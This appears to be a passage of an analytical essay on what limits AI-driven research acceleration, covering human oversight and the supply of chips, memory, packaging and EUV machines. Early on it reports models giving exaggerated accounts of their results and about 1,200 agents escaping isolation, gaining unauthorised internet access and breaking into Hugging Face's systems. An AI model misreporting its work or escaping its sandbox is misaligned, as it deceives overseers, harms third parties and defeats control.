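Some of AI agents' work is useful only after a person has checked it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report on its own research, estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

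Researchers don't know which attempts have succeeded until they check them. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Owen and Bye had the same problem in Epoch AI's test, where both models produced exaggerated accounts of their results.

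Human checking limits how fast AI research can go, and more chips cannot remove that limit. If checking a piece of work takes a person a tenth as long as doing it, a team that checks everything can work at most ten times as fast as it could without AI, even with unlimited agents and computing power. Google DeepMind's report on its own progress in October 2026 gives a rough idea of how much people are still involved. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*.

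This type of limit should weaken as agents get more reliable. But people may also want to supervise AI because they do not trust its aims, and making it more capable would not change that. Chan and colleagues recount that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking cybersecurity tests in isolation found a way to coordinate, gained unauthorised internet access and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning while it improved security and monitoring. The documented time its researchers spend on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September.

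Faster chips or more capable agents might not have shortened that pause. Chan and colleagues note that recent AI systems have become harder to oversee, so careful supervision might take more time as AI improves. But a company can choose to supervise less, especially if it fears losing to a rival. Human oversight could therefore slow a takeoff by a lot or hardly at all, and the size of the effect can't be predicted from tests of what AI can do.

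### The pace of progress inside the companies

Companies can also look for an acceleration in what they produce. In its October report, Google DeepMind found none, as its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and more organisational investment. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, was a major factor in the company's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

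The two statements can be reconciled. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a company needs more and more research effort to maintain its pace, and AI could be supplying much of that extra effort while the trend stays straight. Or the situation may have changed between October and late November, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking loosely. The explanation for Gemini 4 Argon supports the view that chips matter. But the early claim is about experiments, and extra computing power can go to a longer training run as easily as to more experiments.

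OpenAI's figures are also ambiguous. In *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the Russian technology site iXBT reports that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI estimates a rate of 14 points a year since late 2024, so this would be a modest acceleration if the two versions of the index are comparable. Over roughly the same period, agents' working time at OpenAI rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, whereas one might expect it to stagnate if agents were mostly waiting for chips. OpenAI said the rise coincided with both wider use of its coding agent and a larger supply of computing power, so it can't show which was responsible. The company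 expects that computing power could become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks ease.

METR (2026) gives two reasons for caution about this kind of evidence. Reports of what AI has contributed to research tend to favour its successes. Capability trends also lag behind events, because nobody can measure an improvement until it is in a finished model, so a company could already be accelerating without its index showing it. By the time the improvement can be measured, human effort and training compute have also contributed to it.

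### Asking researchers

OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30%. In a separate question about headcount, the median was 40%. The company did not ask how fast research would go with less of either, so the answers are only indirect evidence about that.

Suppose a typical researcher considers the two losses equally bad. In the Cobb-Douglas function, with α as the weight of compute, this means:

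0.7^α = 0.6^(1−α)

α comes out at about 0.59, or 0.60 with ρ at −0.4, not far below the two thirds that Ho and Whitfill took from research budgets. The survey therefore offers some support for a large weight on compute but almost no information about ρ, because cuts of 30% or 40% are too small to show how strict the ceiling is.

By the same calculation, if losing the agents is as bad as losing 30% of compute, research without them would run at about 81% of its present speed, so agents make it roughly a quarter faster. Poor judgement, scarce experiments and time spent checking could each explain why so much agent labour produces such a small gain. The calculation assumes that people answered with research speed in mind. The loss they were asked about also lasts three months, which gives a team little time to adapt.

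OpenAI's staff still see a large gap in skill between people and AI. Researchers working on safety and on refining trained models credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some who work on the main stage of training said they had developed parts of the approach with the coding agent, and one said it had suggested important ideas. One researcher in this second group still thought people were better at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure that this would last.

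The survey of eight AI researchers that Davidson cites is about skill alone. Their median guess was a sixfold speed-up if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher. That is slightly above the ceiling of 5.7 that ρ = −0.4 implies with equal weights, and more than double the ceiling of 2.8 with compute's weight at two thirds. These researchers evidently did not believe in a ceiling that low, or thought that better researchers could get round it by choosing better experiments. But only eight people were guessing about a hypothetical company, and even its staff would be no better than the best people today.

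Experiments can replace some of this guesswork. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a program for refining AI models run faster. METR randomly gave each person either Fable 5 or an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot measured how much better AI helps people with a single engineering problem, and it did not test the effect of having fewer chips. Randomly varying the participants' computing budgets as well would show whether the better model's advantage shrinks when people can run fewer experiments.

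## What has limited chip production since 2023

The evidence on how badly AI researchers need more chips is thin, but there is far more on how fast factories can supply them, because chip companies publish their accounts and plans and several research groups follow them closely. For much of the time since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, buyers have wanted more AI chips than the industry could make. The main limit on production has changed about once a year, from packaging to memory to processor wafers, and the machines that print the wafers look likely to be next.

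### How an AI chip is made

Fabs build many copies of an AI chip at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. TSMC fabricates about 90% of the most advanced processors. The industry names each generation of the manufacturing process after a length, such as 5 or 3 nanometres, and a smaller number means finer circuits. A 3-nanometre wafer goes through thousands of steps, including about 70 rounds in which the fab coats it with a light-sensitive chemical and prints a pattern on it using a stencil called a mask.

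About 20 of those patterns are so fine that the fab prints them with ASML's EUV machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes how they work in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had earlier interviewed Shulman. A laser hits each tiny droplet of tin three times until it gives off EUV light, and a series of nearly perfect mirrors, made by the German company Zeiss, focuses the light on the wafer. ASML assembles each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and rebuilds it there, which takes many months.

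The processor also needs memory that can feed it data fast enough. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make this high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking memory chips. TSMC then sets the processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a form of advanced packaging that it calls CoWoS. Server manufacturers combine the finished chips with ordinary processors, more memory and networking equipment. According to Epoch AI, TSMC makes the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before.

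Some of these steps are much quicker to expand than others. The building times in the table come from Dylan Patel, the packaging figure from Epoch AI's estimates, and the wait for an EUV machine from Jacob (2026), *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years*.

| Step | Who controls it | Time needed to expand |
|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | TSMC | 2–3 years for a new fab |
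| EUV machines | ASML | More than a year from order to delivery |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | About 2 years for a new fab |
| Advanced packaging | Mostly TSMC | Capacity grew nearly fivefold in two years |
| Data centres | Cloud and AI companies | Less than a year |

A shortage of packaging or data centres can pass fairly quickly, while a shortage of wafers, memory or EUV machines usually results from decisions companies made years earlier.

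### How fast computing capacity has grown

Epoch AI estimates sales of each type of AI chip from company accounts and analysts' reports, then converts them into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a leading chip of 2023. By this count, the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. By early 2026 it had reached the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

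That is growth in the stock of chips, but growth in output has slowed. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power the industry added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. After a surge in output, the stock can grow faster than output for a while, because the new chips greatly outnumber the old ones. If output keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will settle at that rate too. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant, and Nvidia had not yet reported any sales of Rubin, its next generation of chips, at the time.

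Computing power has grown because companies sold both more chips and better ones. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 174,000 AI chips in the last quarter of 2022 and about 466,000 in the last quarter of 2023, 2.7 times as many. Their combined computing power grew more, 5.8-fold, because buyers moved from the A100 to the H100, which has about three times its computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their combined computing power doubled.

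### Working out which component was scarcest

A chip designer that buys a small share of a component can get more by outbidding other customers, but one that already buys nearly all of it can get more only when the manufacturers expand. Epoch AI therefore looks for the component of which AI chips take the largest share. It estimates how many chips of each type the designers sold or held in stock, multiplies by the amount of silicon, memory and packaging in each one, and divides by world supply. The supply figures cover slightly earlier periods than the sales figures because components are made weeks before the chips ship.

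In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and over 90% of its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only about 12% of its most advanced processor wafers (made on 3- to 5-nanometre lines). Epoch AI concludes that packaging and memory limited AI chip output that year more than processor wafers did.

The 90% figure for packaging is stronger evidence of a shortage than the 90% figure for HBM. Epoch AI compares packaging use with estimated capacity, so a share that high means TSMC's packaging lines were nearly full. It compares HBM use with the size of the HBM market in dollars. Almost all HBM goes into AI chips, so the leading designers would account for most of the spending even if manufacturers could have made much more. Their share also rose partly because new American export controls closed off most HBM sales to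 Chinese customers. Samsung shipped those customers an estimated 7 million stacks in December 2024 alone, just before the controls closed off that trade.

The behavior of buyers and sellers is better evidence of a memory shortage. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that all three HBM makers had effectively sold out. Large customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the EUV machines to go in them.

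Quarterly figures show the limit shifting from packaging toward memory. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity. TSMC expanded that capacity quickly, and the designers' share fell to about 80–85%. Meanwhile, the designers needed much more memory, partly because each chip carried more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, up from 141 on the earlier H200. The designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about two thirds of the increase.

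Processor wafers were also scarce, because TSMC's advanced lines were busy making chips for phones and computers. But AI companies could get more wafers by paying more, and they did so in 2026.

### Wafers and memory in 2026

In January 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors that his customers' customers had told him they had arranged electricity years in advance and that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* traces the shortage to TSMC's investment, which fell slightly in both 2023 and 2024 while cloud companies were greatly increasing theirs. Wei expected the $52–56 billion that TSMC then planned to spend in 2026 to add almost nothing to that year's output, a little in 2027, and much more in 2028 and 2029.

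Most of the main families of AI chips also moved to TSMC's 3-nanometre lines at about the same time. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis report (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), estimates that AI takes just under 60% of those lines' output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027, including the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI servers. TSMC was running the lines beyond their nominal capacity and moving some steps to other fabs, but it would not be able to meet demand fully for two years. It had no space for more equipment in its clean rooms, the halls where a fab's machines stand. To keep out dust, a fab replaces all the air in these rooms every three seconds, according to Dylan Patel.

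By then, packaging was a smaller problem. Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC has no reason to build more packaging lines than its wafers can fill. Intel and specialist packaging companies can also take some of the work.

Memory makers were also short of clean rooms. They lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs. When higher prices led them to start again, new space was unlikely to open before late 2027 or 2028. Micron bought an existing fab in Taiwan instead of waiting. Dylan Patel says that developers were paying up to $2.40 an hour to rent an H100, a chip more than three years old that costs about $1.40 an hour to provide. Its rental price would have fallen if newer, better chips had been plentiful.

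AI companies can take memory from phones and computers, but not efficiently, because HBM uses three to four times as much wafer as ordinary memory for the same amount of data. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 25% fall in sales of consumer devices would free ordinary memory equal to nearly 80% of 2026 demand for HBM. The same wafers would produce only a third to a quarter as much HBM, or about 20–27% of that demand. Manufacturers might also not want to switch, because ordinary memory had become about as profitable as HBM.

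It is also unclear how far device sales will fall. Dylan Patel suggested that smartphone sales might drop from 1.1 billion to 800 million in 2026, a fall of more than a quarter. In the same month, Chiam and colleagues at the same firm expected consumer shipments to fall by 10–15%, which they thought was too little to end the memory shortage.

### The shortage reaches ASML

In April 2026, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told shareholders that the company would avoid becoming the industry's bottleneck "by all possible means". In July, ASML (2026) said it would ship about 65 standard EUV machines that year, could make about 30% more in 2027, and was considering a further 30% increase for 2028. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* puts the resulting capacity at 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028.

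By October, ASML said it would be unable to meet demand in either 2027 or 2028. It was looking for ways to make perhaps a dozen more machines a year than the planned 110, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Its new factory in Eindhoven will not help until 2029. Until then, ASML can assemble machines faster, sell faster models and upgrade machines that customers already have, according to CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026). Some upgrades are mostly software and raise output immediately.

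TSMC had said in July that it did not expect equipment supply to constrain its expansion, but that was three months before ASML's warning, when ASML still hoped to keep up with demand. TSMC could still be right even if ASML is short of machines, because it is ASML's largest customer and may expect to get machines before others do. In the near term, it is also short of clean rooms to put them in. A shortage of machines could hurt memory makers more. They accounted for 46% of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

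### How computing power can outgrow the machines

ASML plans to increase its output by 30% a year, while the stock of AI computing power has more than tripled each year. There is no contradiction, because the number of machines is only one of three things that determine how much AI computing power the industry makes:

AI computing output = manufacturing capacity × AI's share of it × computing power per wafer

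Dylan Patel estimates that the world had 250 to 300 EUV machines in early 2026. Starting from 275, adding 65, then 85, then 110 machines in successive years increases the total by about 25% a year. If capacity grows by 25% in a year, AI's share of it rises from 20% to 33%, and each wafer yields 1.6 times as much computing power, AI computing output grows 3.3-fold that year (1.25 × 1.65 × 1.6).

The second factor, AI's share, cannot grow beyond 100%. The next table uses Chiam and colleagues' figures for TSMC's 3-nanometre lines, rounding "just under 60%" to 60%. It assumes that capacity keeps growing by 25% a year, that AI takes all of it from 2028, and that computing power per wafer grows 1.4-fold a year, a rate chosen to match the recent 2.5-fold growth in output.

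| Period | AI's share | AI wafers | AI computing output | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 to 2027 | 60% to 86% | × 1.8 | × 2.5 | 9 months |
| 2027 to 2028 | 86% to 100% | × 1.45 | × 2.0 | 12 months |
| 2028 to 2029 | 100% | × 1.25 | × 1.75 | 15 months |

In practice, the slowdown would probably be more gradual. Phone makers are moving to TSMC's new 2-nanometre lines and AI chips will follow, so AI companies will be able to outbid other customers on a second set of lines. Phone and computer makers will also keep some capacity at almost any price. But AI's share might stop rising earlier if memory runs short, since extra processors are useless without it.

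Computing power per wafer is the least certain of the three factors. According to Dylan Patel, Nvidia makes its chips three to four times as powerful every two years. Part of that gain comes from putting more silicon in each chip, which does not increase the computing power per wafer.

AI's share of capacity matters a great deal for a sudden takeoff because TSMC can give a phone maker's wafers to an AI company within months, without waiting for a new fab. If AI already has 86% of the most suitable lines, taking the rest would raise AI chip output by only about a sixth. A developer that suddenly wanted far more chips in 2028 would therefore have much less capacity to take from other industries than in 2025.

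### A ceiling for 2030

Dylan Patel expects EUV machines to be the main limit on AI chips by 2028 or 2029, and he estimates how many chips they could make. He measures output in gigawatts, meaning the power of the data centres that a year's chips could fill. For one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips, he counts:

- 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre processors. Each goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes.
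- 6,000 wafers of 5-nanometre chips and 170,000 wafers of memory, which bring the total to about 2 million passes.

A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000 passes a year

Two million passes therefore take about 3.4 machines, which he rounds to 3.5. Starting from 250 to 300 machines, and assuming ASML's output grows from about 70 a year to 100, he expects about 700 machines by the end of 2030. Dividing 700 by 3.5 gives 200 gigawatts a year.

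By comparison, all the AI chips that Epoch AI had counted by early 2026 would draw a little over 10 gigawatts, excluding the rest of the data centre. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has spoken of wanting a gigawatt a week in 2030, which would take about a quarter of the 200 gigawatts.

Most of the room for growth comes from taking machines away from other products. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, the roughly 275 that existed in early 2026 could have made nearly 80 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they had made nothing else. Dylan Patel expected American data centres to add about 20 gigawatts in 2026, which suggests that AI was using roughly a quarter of the machines' time, though his figure leaves out the rest of the world. Going from 20 gigawatts to 200 would need about 2.5 times as many machines and about four times the share of their time.

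He acknowledges that AI will not get every machine and that he ignores improvements in the machines' speed. Each row of the next table changes one of his assumptions.

| Change | Gigawatts a year |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| AI gets 60% of the machines' time | 120 |
| Each 3-nanometre wafer needs 25 EUV passes instead of 20 | 176 |
| ASML follows its plan to 2028, then keeps adding 30% a year | 247 |
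| Machines handle a third more wafers an hour | 267 |

All four changes together give about 174 gigawatts, close to his starting figure. None is far-fetched. ASML's plan for 110 machines in 2028 already exceeds the output he expected by 2030, and the machines have quickly become faster in the past. But ASML says that the newest generations of memory need more printing per wafer. Counting machines at the end of 2030 also slightly overstates that year's output, because those delivered late in the year would hardly contribute.

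ASML's October announcement supports his view of where the limit would move, although the shortage is due to start in 2027, earlier than he expected. It gives less support to his explanation. He stressed how hard it would be to expand ASML's suppliers, especially Zeiss, but Fouquet said in October that they were not the limiting factor.

The ceiling is a much better guide to electricity use than to computing power. It limits how many wafers the machines can print, but later chips will do more with each wafer and each watt. Counting operations per second also leaves out some of the improvement. Epoch AI found that in the year to November 2026, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. According to Dylan Patel, Nvidia's Blackwell chips run some models about 20 times as fast as the previous generation when each user needs a quick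 response, although TSMC makes both on similar lines. Most of the gain comes from moving data faster within and between chips. If AI research mostly needs more AI workers, a limit on wafers leaves plenty of room for growth.

The industry could also make AI chips on older 7-nanometre lines, as China does with less advanced printing machines. In the interview, Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that Nvidia's A100, made on 7-nanometre lines, does about a third as many calculations per second as a much newer chip when both use the same number format. Dylan Patel replied that the difference is much larger in practice, because a model has to be split across more of the smaller chips, which lose time passing data to each other. He still thought companies might use the older lines if they became desperate enough for computing power.

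### Caution about demand

Some of the shortage comes from chipmakers' caution about adding capacity, which Shulman described. Almost all of a chip manufacturer's costs are in its buildings and machines, and these costs do not fall when demand does. Wei admitted to being "very nervous" about TSMC's planned spending and said investing carelessly would be a disaster for the company. By October, TSMC had raised its planned spending for 2026 to $60–64 billion.

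The caution compounds along the supply chain. Dylan Patel says that AI developers know how many chips they need, Nvidia plans for slightly fewer, and each supplier behind it does the same. He says some suppliers plan for half of what their customer wants. If four companies in a row each plan for just 10% less than their customer wants, the last one builds only 66% of what the developers asked for.

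AI developers have been cautious too. According to Dylan Patel, Anthropic bought less computing power than it thought it could use, to avoid any risk of bankruptcy. It then had to look for more at short notice when its sales grew rapidly. OpenAI signed much larger deals, but for about four months, until it raised $110 billion, other companies refused to sell to it because they doubted that it could pay.

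Stratechery argues that TSMC's caution about investing passes the risk to its customers, who lose sales when they cannot get enough chips. In this view, TSMC will invest much more only if it fears losing business to Samsung or Intel. TSMC's customers could create that competition by buying from those companies, but moving a chip to another manufacturer takes years and might make the chip worse.

Suppliers have found other ways to protect themselves. ASML now asks for down payments that its finance chief, Roger Dassen, called "enough to hurt" if a customer cancels. Memory makers and TSMC are signing longer contracts with their own customers, which gives them more confidence to expand. Good evidence of demand can therefore overcome suppliers' reluctance to expand, though the extra chips still arrive years later. It cannot overcome a shortage of mirrors or clean rooms in the same way.

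Investors may also stop funding AI. In October 2026, the cost of insuring against defaults by American technology companies reached a record, and ASML's shares fell 5% in a day during a wider market fall. An analyst at the investment bank Jefferies listed the financing of AI projects among the risks to ASML. Epoch AI notes that investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so producing computing power faster would require dramatic economic changes.

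Even keeping output growing at the present pace of 2.5-fold a year would be expensive. By Dylan Patel's figures, Nvidia makes its chips three to four times as powerful every two years and raises their price by 50–100%, so a dollar buys roughly 1.2 to 1.6 times as much computing power each year. Spending would therefore have to multiply by roughly 1.5 to 2 each year. Starting from $1 trillion a year, it would reach between about $3.6 trillion and $8.5 trillion a year after three years, if the cost of everything else in a data centre rose in step with the cost of the chips. Revenue from AI that did a large part of the world's work could justify such spending, but chip manufacturers would have to start building the fabs two or three years before that revenue arrived.

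## Forecasts of how far AI could speed up chip production

A company that wants to double its chip output today needs thousands of engineers, tens of billions of dollars and several years. Abundant AI labour could do the engineers' work, and profits from AI might pay for the expansion, but forecasters disagree about how long it would still take. Their forecasts are engineering judgements, because nobody has yet used that much AI labour in the chip industry. The forecasts depend on what each forecaster assumes AI can do and on whether they measure output in wafers or computing power.

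### Thinking and waiting

An engineer who builds AI systems for a chip fab has written a detailed sceptical forecast. The engineer assumes that, starting tomorrow, AI can do all digital office work at ten times human speed. The AI could design the building, plan deliveries, trace the causes of defects and train technicians. People would still do the physical work, and some steps would take as long as before, however good the plan.

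| Stage | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Constructing the building | Design, logistics, the order of work | Steelwork, bad weather, and concrete that needs about a month to reach full strength |
| Making an EUV machine | Design and planning | Grinding the optics, then 7–9 months to assemble the machine and install it in the fab |
| Testing new equipment | Interpreting the results | Running it for weeks or months until slow faults appear |
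| Getting a new process to work reliably | Finding the causes of defects | 1–2 years of trial batches, each of which can take months |

The last stage is improving yield, the share of a fab's chips that work. Processing a wafer takes thousands of steps, which affect each other in ways nobody fully understands. For example, a change at step 50 can cause a defect at step 350. Some faults appear only when a fab is processing a thousand wafers a day. Engineers therefore run real wafers, study the failures, adjust the process and run more wafers. AI could study the failures almost instantly but would then have to wait for the next batch.

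The engineer estimates that the world's capacity to make advanced chips would grow by 16.8–18.2% a year over the next two or three years, instead of 14%. After three years, capacity would be about 8–11% higher than it would otherwise have been. The engineer thinks humanoid robots would hardly change this, because fabs already run automatically apart from maintenance and repairs. The engineer describes the estimate as a guess from experience, and it does not follow from adding up the times in the table.

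The engineer's forecast may be too low. ASML's plans would expand the world's stock of EUV machines by about 25% a year even without AI of this kind. The number of machines is not a direct measure of capacity, but strong demand alone may have raised growth by more than the engineer expects from AI. AI could also get a process working in fewer batches by testing more changes at once or using simulations to rule out the worst ones. The engineer argues that nobody can simulate a whole process accurately enough to skip the trials, but using simulations to skip only some of them would still save months.

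A delay also does not limit how much a company can build, because concrete takes a month to harden whether the company is building one fab or fifty. Waiting times determine when the first extra chips arrive, but the number of extra chips depends on money, suppliers and skilled workers. The sceptical forecast is therefore much stronger for the next two or three years than for the next ten. The engineer would reconsider if AI helped ASML raise its output from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML plans to reach 110 in 2028.

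### How much of the delay is physical

Construction times vary a lot between countries, which helps to separate physical waiting from other causes of delay. In *No Permits, No Fabs*, a report for a Georgetown University research centre, VerWey (2021) averaged the time from the start of construction to the start of production for about 635 new fabs.

| Region | Average days, 1990–2020 | Average days, 2010–2020 |
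|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 | – |
| South Korea | 620 | – |
| Taiwan | 654 | 642 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 | – |
| China | 701 | 675 |
| The Americas | 736 | 918 (United States only) |
| Southeast Asia | 781 | – |

The averages cover older types of fabs as well as advanced ones and leave out extensions to existing sites. They also leave out the time companies spend applying for permits before construction starts. Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, which has worked on close to 300 fabs, included permits and design in the figures he gave an industry conference in 2025. He put the time until a fab can start making wafers at 38 months in the United States, 34 in Europe and about 20 in Taiwan, according to Semiconductor Digest.

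Building a fab takes about 38 months in the United States and about 20 in Taiwan. Concrete hardens at the same rate in both places, so the 18-month difference must have other causes. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes it to slow permits and to American builders not working around the clock. Blaschitz stressed experience, saying that Taiwanese construction drawings contain half as much as Western ones because the builders do the same work every day and don't need the detail. American builders have had much less practice. VerWey counted 55 new fabs in the United States in the 1990s but only 22 in the 2010s, while the number in China rose from 14 to 95.

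AI could supply some of that experience. It could also prepare permit applications, though officials would still have to decide on them and neighbours would still have to tolerate building work at night. Money seems to be a smaller obstacle. Construction costs about twice as much in the West, but most of a fab's total cost is for machines, which cost about the same everywhere. Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* puts the difference in total cost at about 20%.

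AI has less room to speed up the world's chip output than one would expect from the American figures, because TSMC makes most advanced processors in Taiwan, where builders are already fast. Fabs there took an average of 610 days to build in the 1990s and 642 in the 2010s. Decades of practice did not shorten the average, although fabs also became larger and more complex. About 20 months may be close to the minimum for present methods, and AI would have to find new ones to do much better.

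### The optimistic case

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* notes that the number of AI chips produced already doubles about every year, and says faster growth is likely but not how much faster. Its argument rests on financial incentives. If a chip costs $2 an hour to run and does the work of a skilled person, it could earn $20 or even $200 an hour. Investors would put trillions of dollars into making more chips, and AI companies would assign hundreds of millions of AI workers to the task. 80,000 Hours assumes that AI can do whole jobs without supervision. It also describes a slower takeoff, driven mainly by chips and robots, that builds up over 5 to 20 years.

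Shulman suggested in his interview with Dwarkesh Patel that AI could direct physical work before there are many robots. He pointed out that factory workers spend much of their time looking at things and deciding what to do, and only part of it moving their hands. An AI could do the looking and deciding through a phone and a headset, and talk an untrained person through each movement. A large fab takes 30–40 million hours of work to build, by Exyte's figures. Few American builders have the expertise, and those who do are in demand elsewhere, according to McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs*. If AI can judge physical work well enough from a camera, its coaching could turn ordinary construction workers into competent fab builders much sooner.

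Shulman compared speeding up chip production with the Second World War, when American factories switched from civilian goods to weapons. That took several years even though the factories already existed. Car factories can't make advanced chips, so the nearest equivalent would be to take over production lines that make chips for phones and computers, which AI companies are already doing.

Shulman's argument about mass production applies to a later stage, in which chip technology has stopped improving. At present, a fab earns most of its profits in the few years when its chips are among the best, so the price of those chips has to cover the cost of developing them. If the technology stood still, the fab could keep making leading chips for much longer, and development costs would become a very small part of the price. Suppliers would save money too. An ASML machine has thousands of parts, some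 of which are made by only one company and needed only by ASML. If the industry made 10 or 100 times as many chips, those companies could mass-produce their parts. The tenfold fall in the cost of computing that Shulman describes comes from savings like these.

The savings depend on the industry becoming much larger first. If ASML raised its output by 30% every year, it would take about nine years to reach ten times its present output. Shulman's argument is therefore mostly about what could happen within a decade, unless AI speeds up ASML and its suppliers. The savings might also be delayed for a long time because AI engineers would keep inventing better manufacturing processes, interrupting the long production runs that make chips cheap, though this would be an even better outcome for anyone who wants more computing power.

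The sceptic and the optimists disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they forecast different things. The sceptic forecasts wafer production capacity and deliberately excludes progress in chip design, while the optimists forecast computing power, which can grow without new fabs if each wafer provides more of it.

### What AI could change first

AI could raise output in working fabs within weeks or months by finding the causes of defects, predicting when machines will break down, and scheduling wafers so that expensive machines are never idle. If 70% of a fab's chips work, though, perfect yield would give it only 43% more good chips. Better scheduling would add even less where machines are already busy. EUV machines run about 90% of the time, according to Dylan Patel, so running them constantly would add about 11%. Companies guard their yields closely, so outsiders can't tell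 how much TSMC's could still improve.

Getting a new chip design into production on an existing line takes many months. AI might finish the design quickly, but the fab then has to make new masks, run a test batch, fix any mistakes and run a production batch. New fabs and EUV machines take years to build. The Korea Times' *Securing equipment emerges as new variable for Korea's chip expansion plans* (2026) gives 18 months to two years as the usual wait for chipmaking equipment, so a fab that AI helped to finish in a year might stand empty for months.

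An invented example shows how much these delays matter. It makes the following assumptions:

- Without AI's help, factories would make 100 chips a year.
- AI starts work on all three routes on the same day.
- In working fabs, it raises yield from 70% to 80% and gets 5% more wafers out of the machines. Together these give 20% more chips, starting after six months.
- A new design gets 50% more computing out of the same silicon. AI spends four months designing it, and the test batch and the first production batch take four months each. Every line then switches to it at once.
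- New fabs increase capacity by half. They deliver their first finished chips after 30 months and run at full output from then on.

The table counts the extra computing power in original chips.

| Route | Extra after 1 year | Extra after 3 years | Extra per year after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running existing fabs better | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| New design on existing lines | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| New fabs and machines | 0 | 25 | 50 |
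| All three together | 10 | 215 | 170 |

The combined figures are larger than the sums because new fabs also use the better design and get the higher yield, so the gains multiply. Without AI, factories would have made 100 chips in the first year and 300 over three years, so AI increases total production by 10% over one year and 72% over three. At the end of the three years, factories are making chips at 2.7 times the rate they would have without AI.

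A software explosion that took less than a year would therefore happen almost entirely on chips that people were going to make anyway. AI's effect on chip production would matter mainly in the years after that. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* similarly argues that government policies on building fabs will matter over the next decade but not before 2028.

The number of chips that new fabs would add depends heavily on the delay. At 20 months, close to the pace in Taiwan, they would add 67 chips in three years instead of 25. At 38 months, the American figure, they would add none. Their contribution also depends on how fast output would have grown without AI. If it would have grown 2.5-fold a year, as it has recently, the new fabs would add about 20% to the three-year total instead of 8%, because most of the chips would be made near the end of the period. But adding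 50% to capacity would then require far more construction.

The gains are guesses, and the published results of AI in this field are much smaller. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU by removing unnecessary bits. Ordinary design software found the same simplification at a later stage. AlphaEvolve had more effect on chips that Google already owned. It found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. Neither result is much evidence of what a million expert AI engineers could do, but a 50% gain from redesign alone would require far more than AI had publicly achieved by then.

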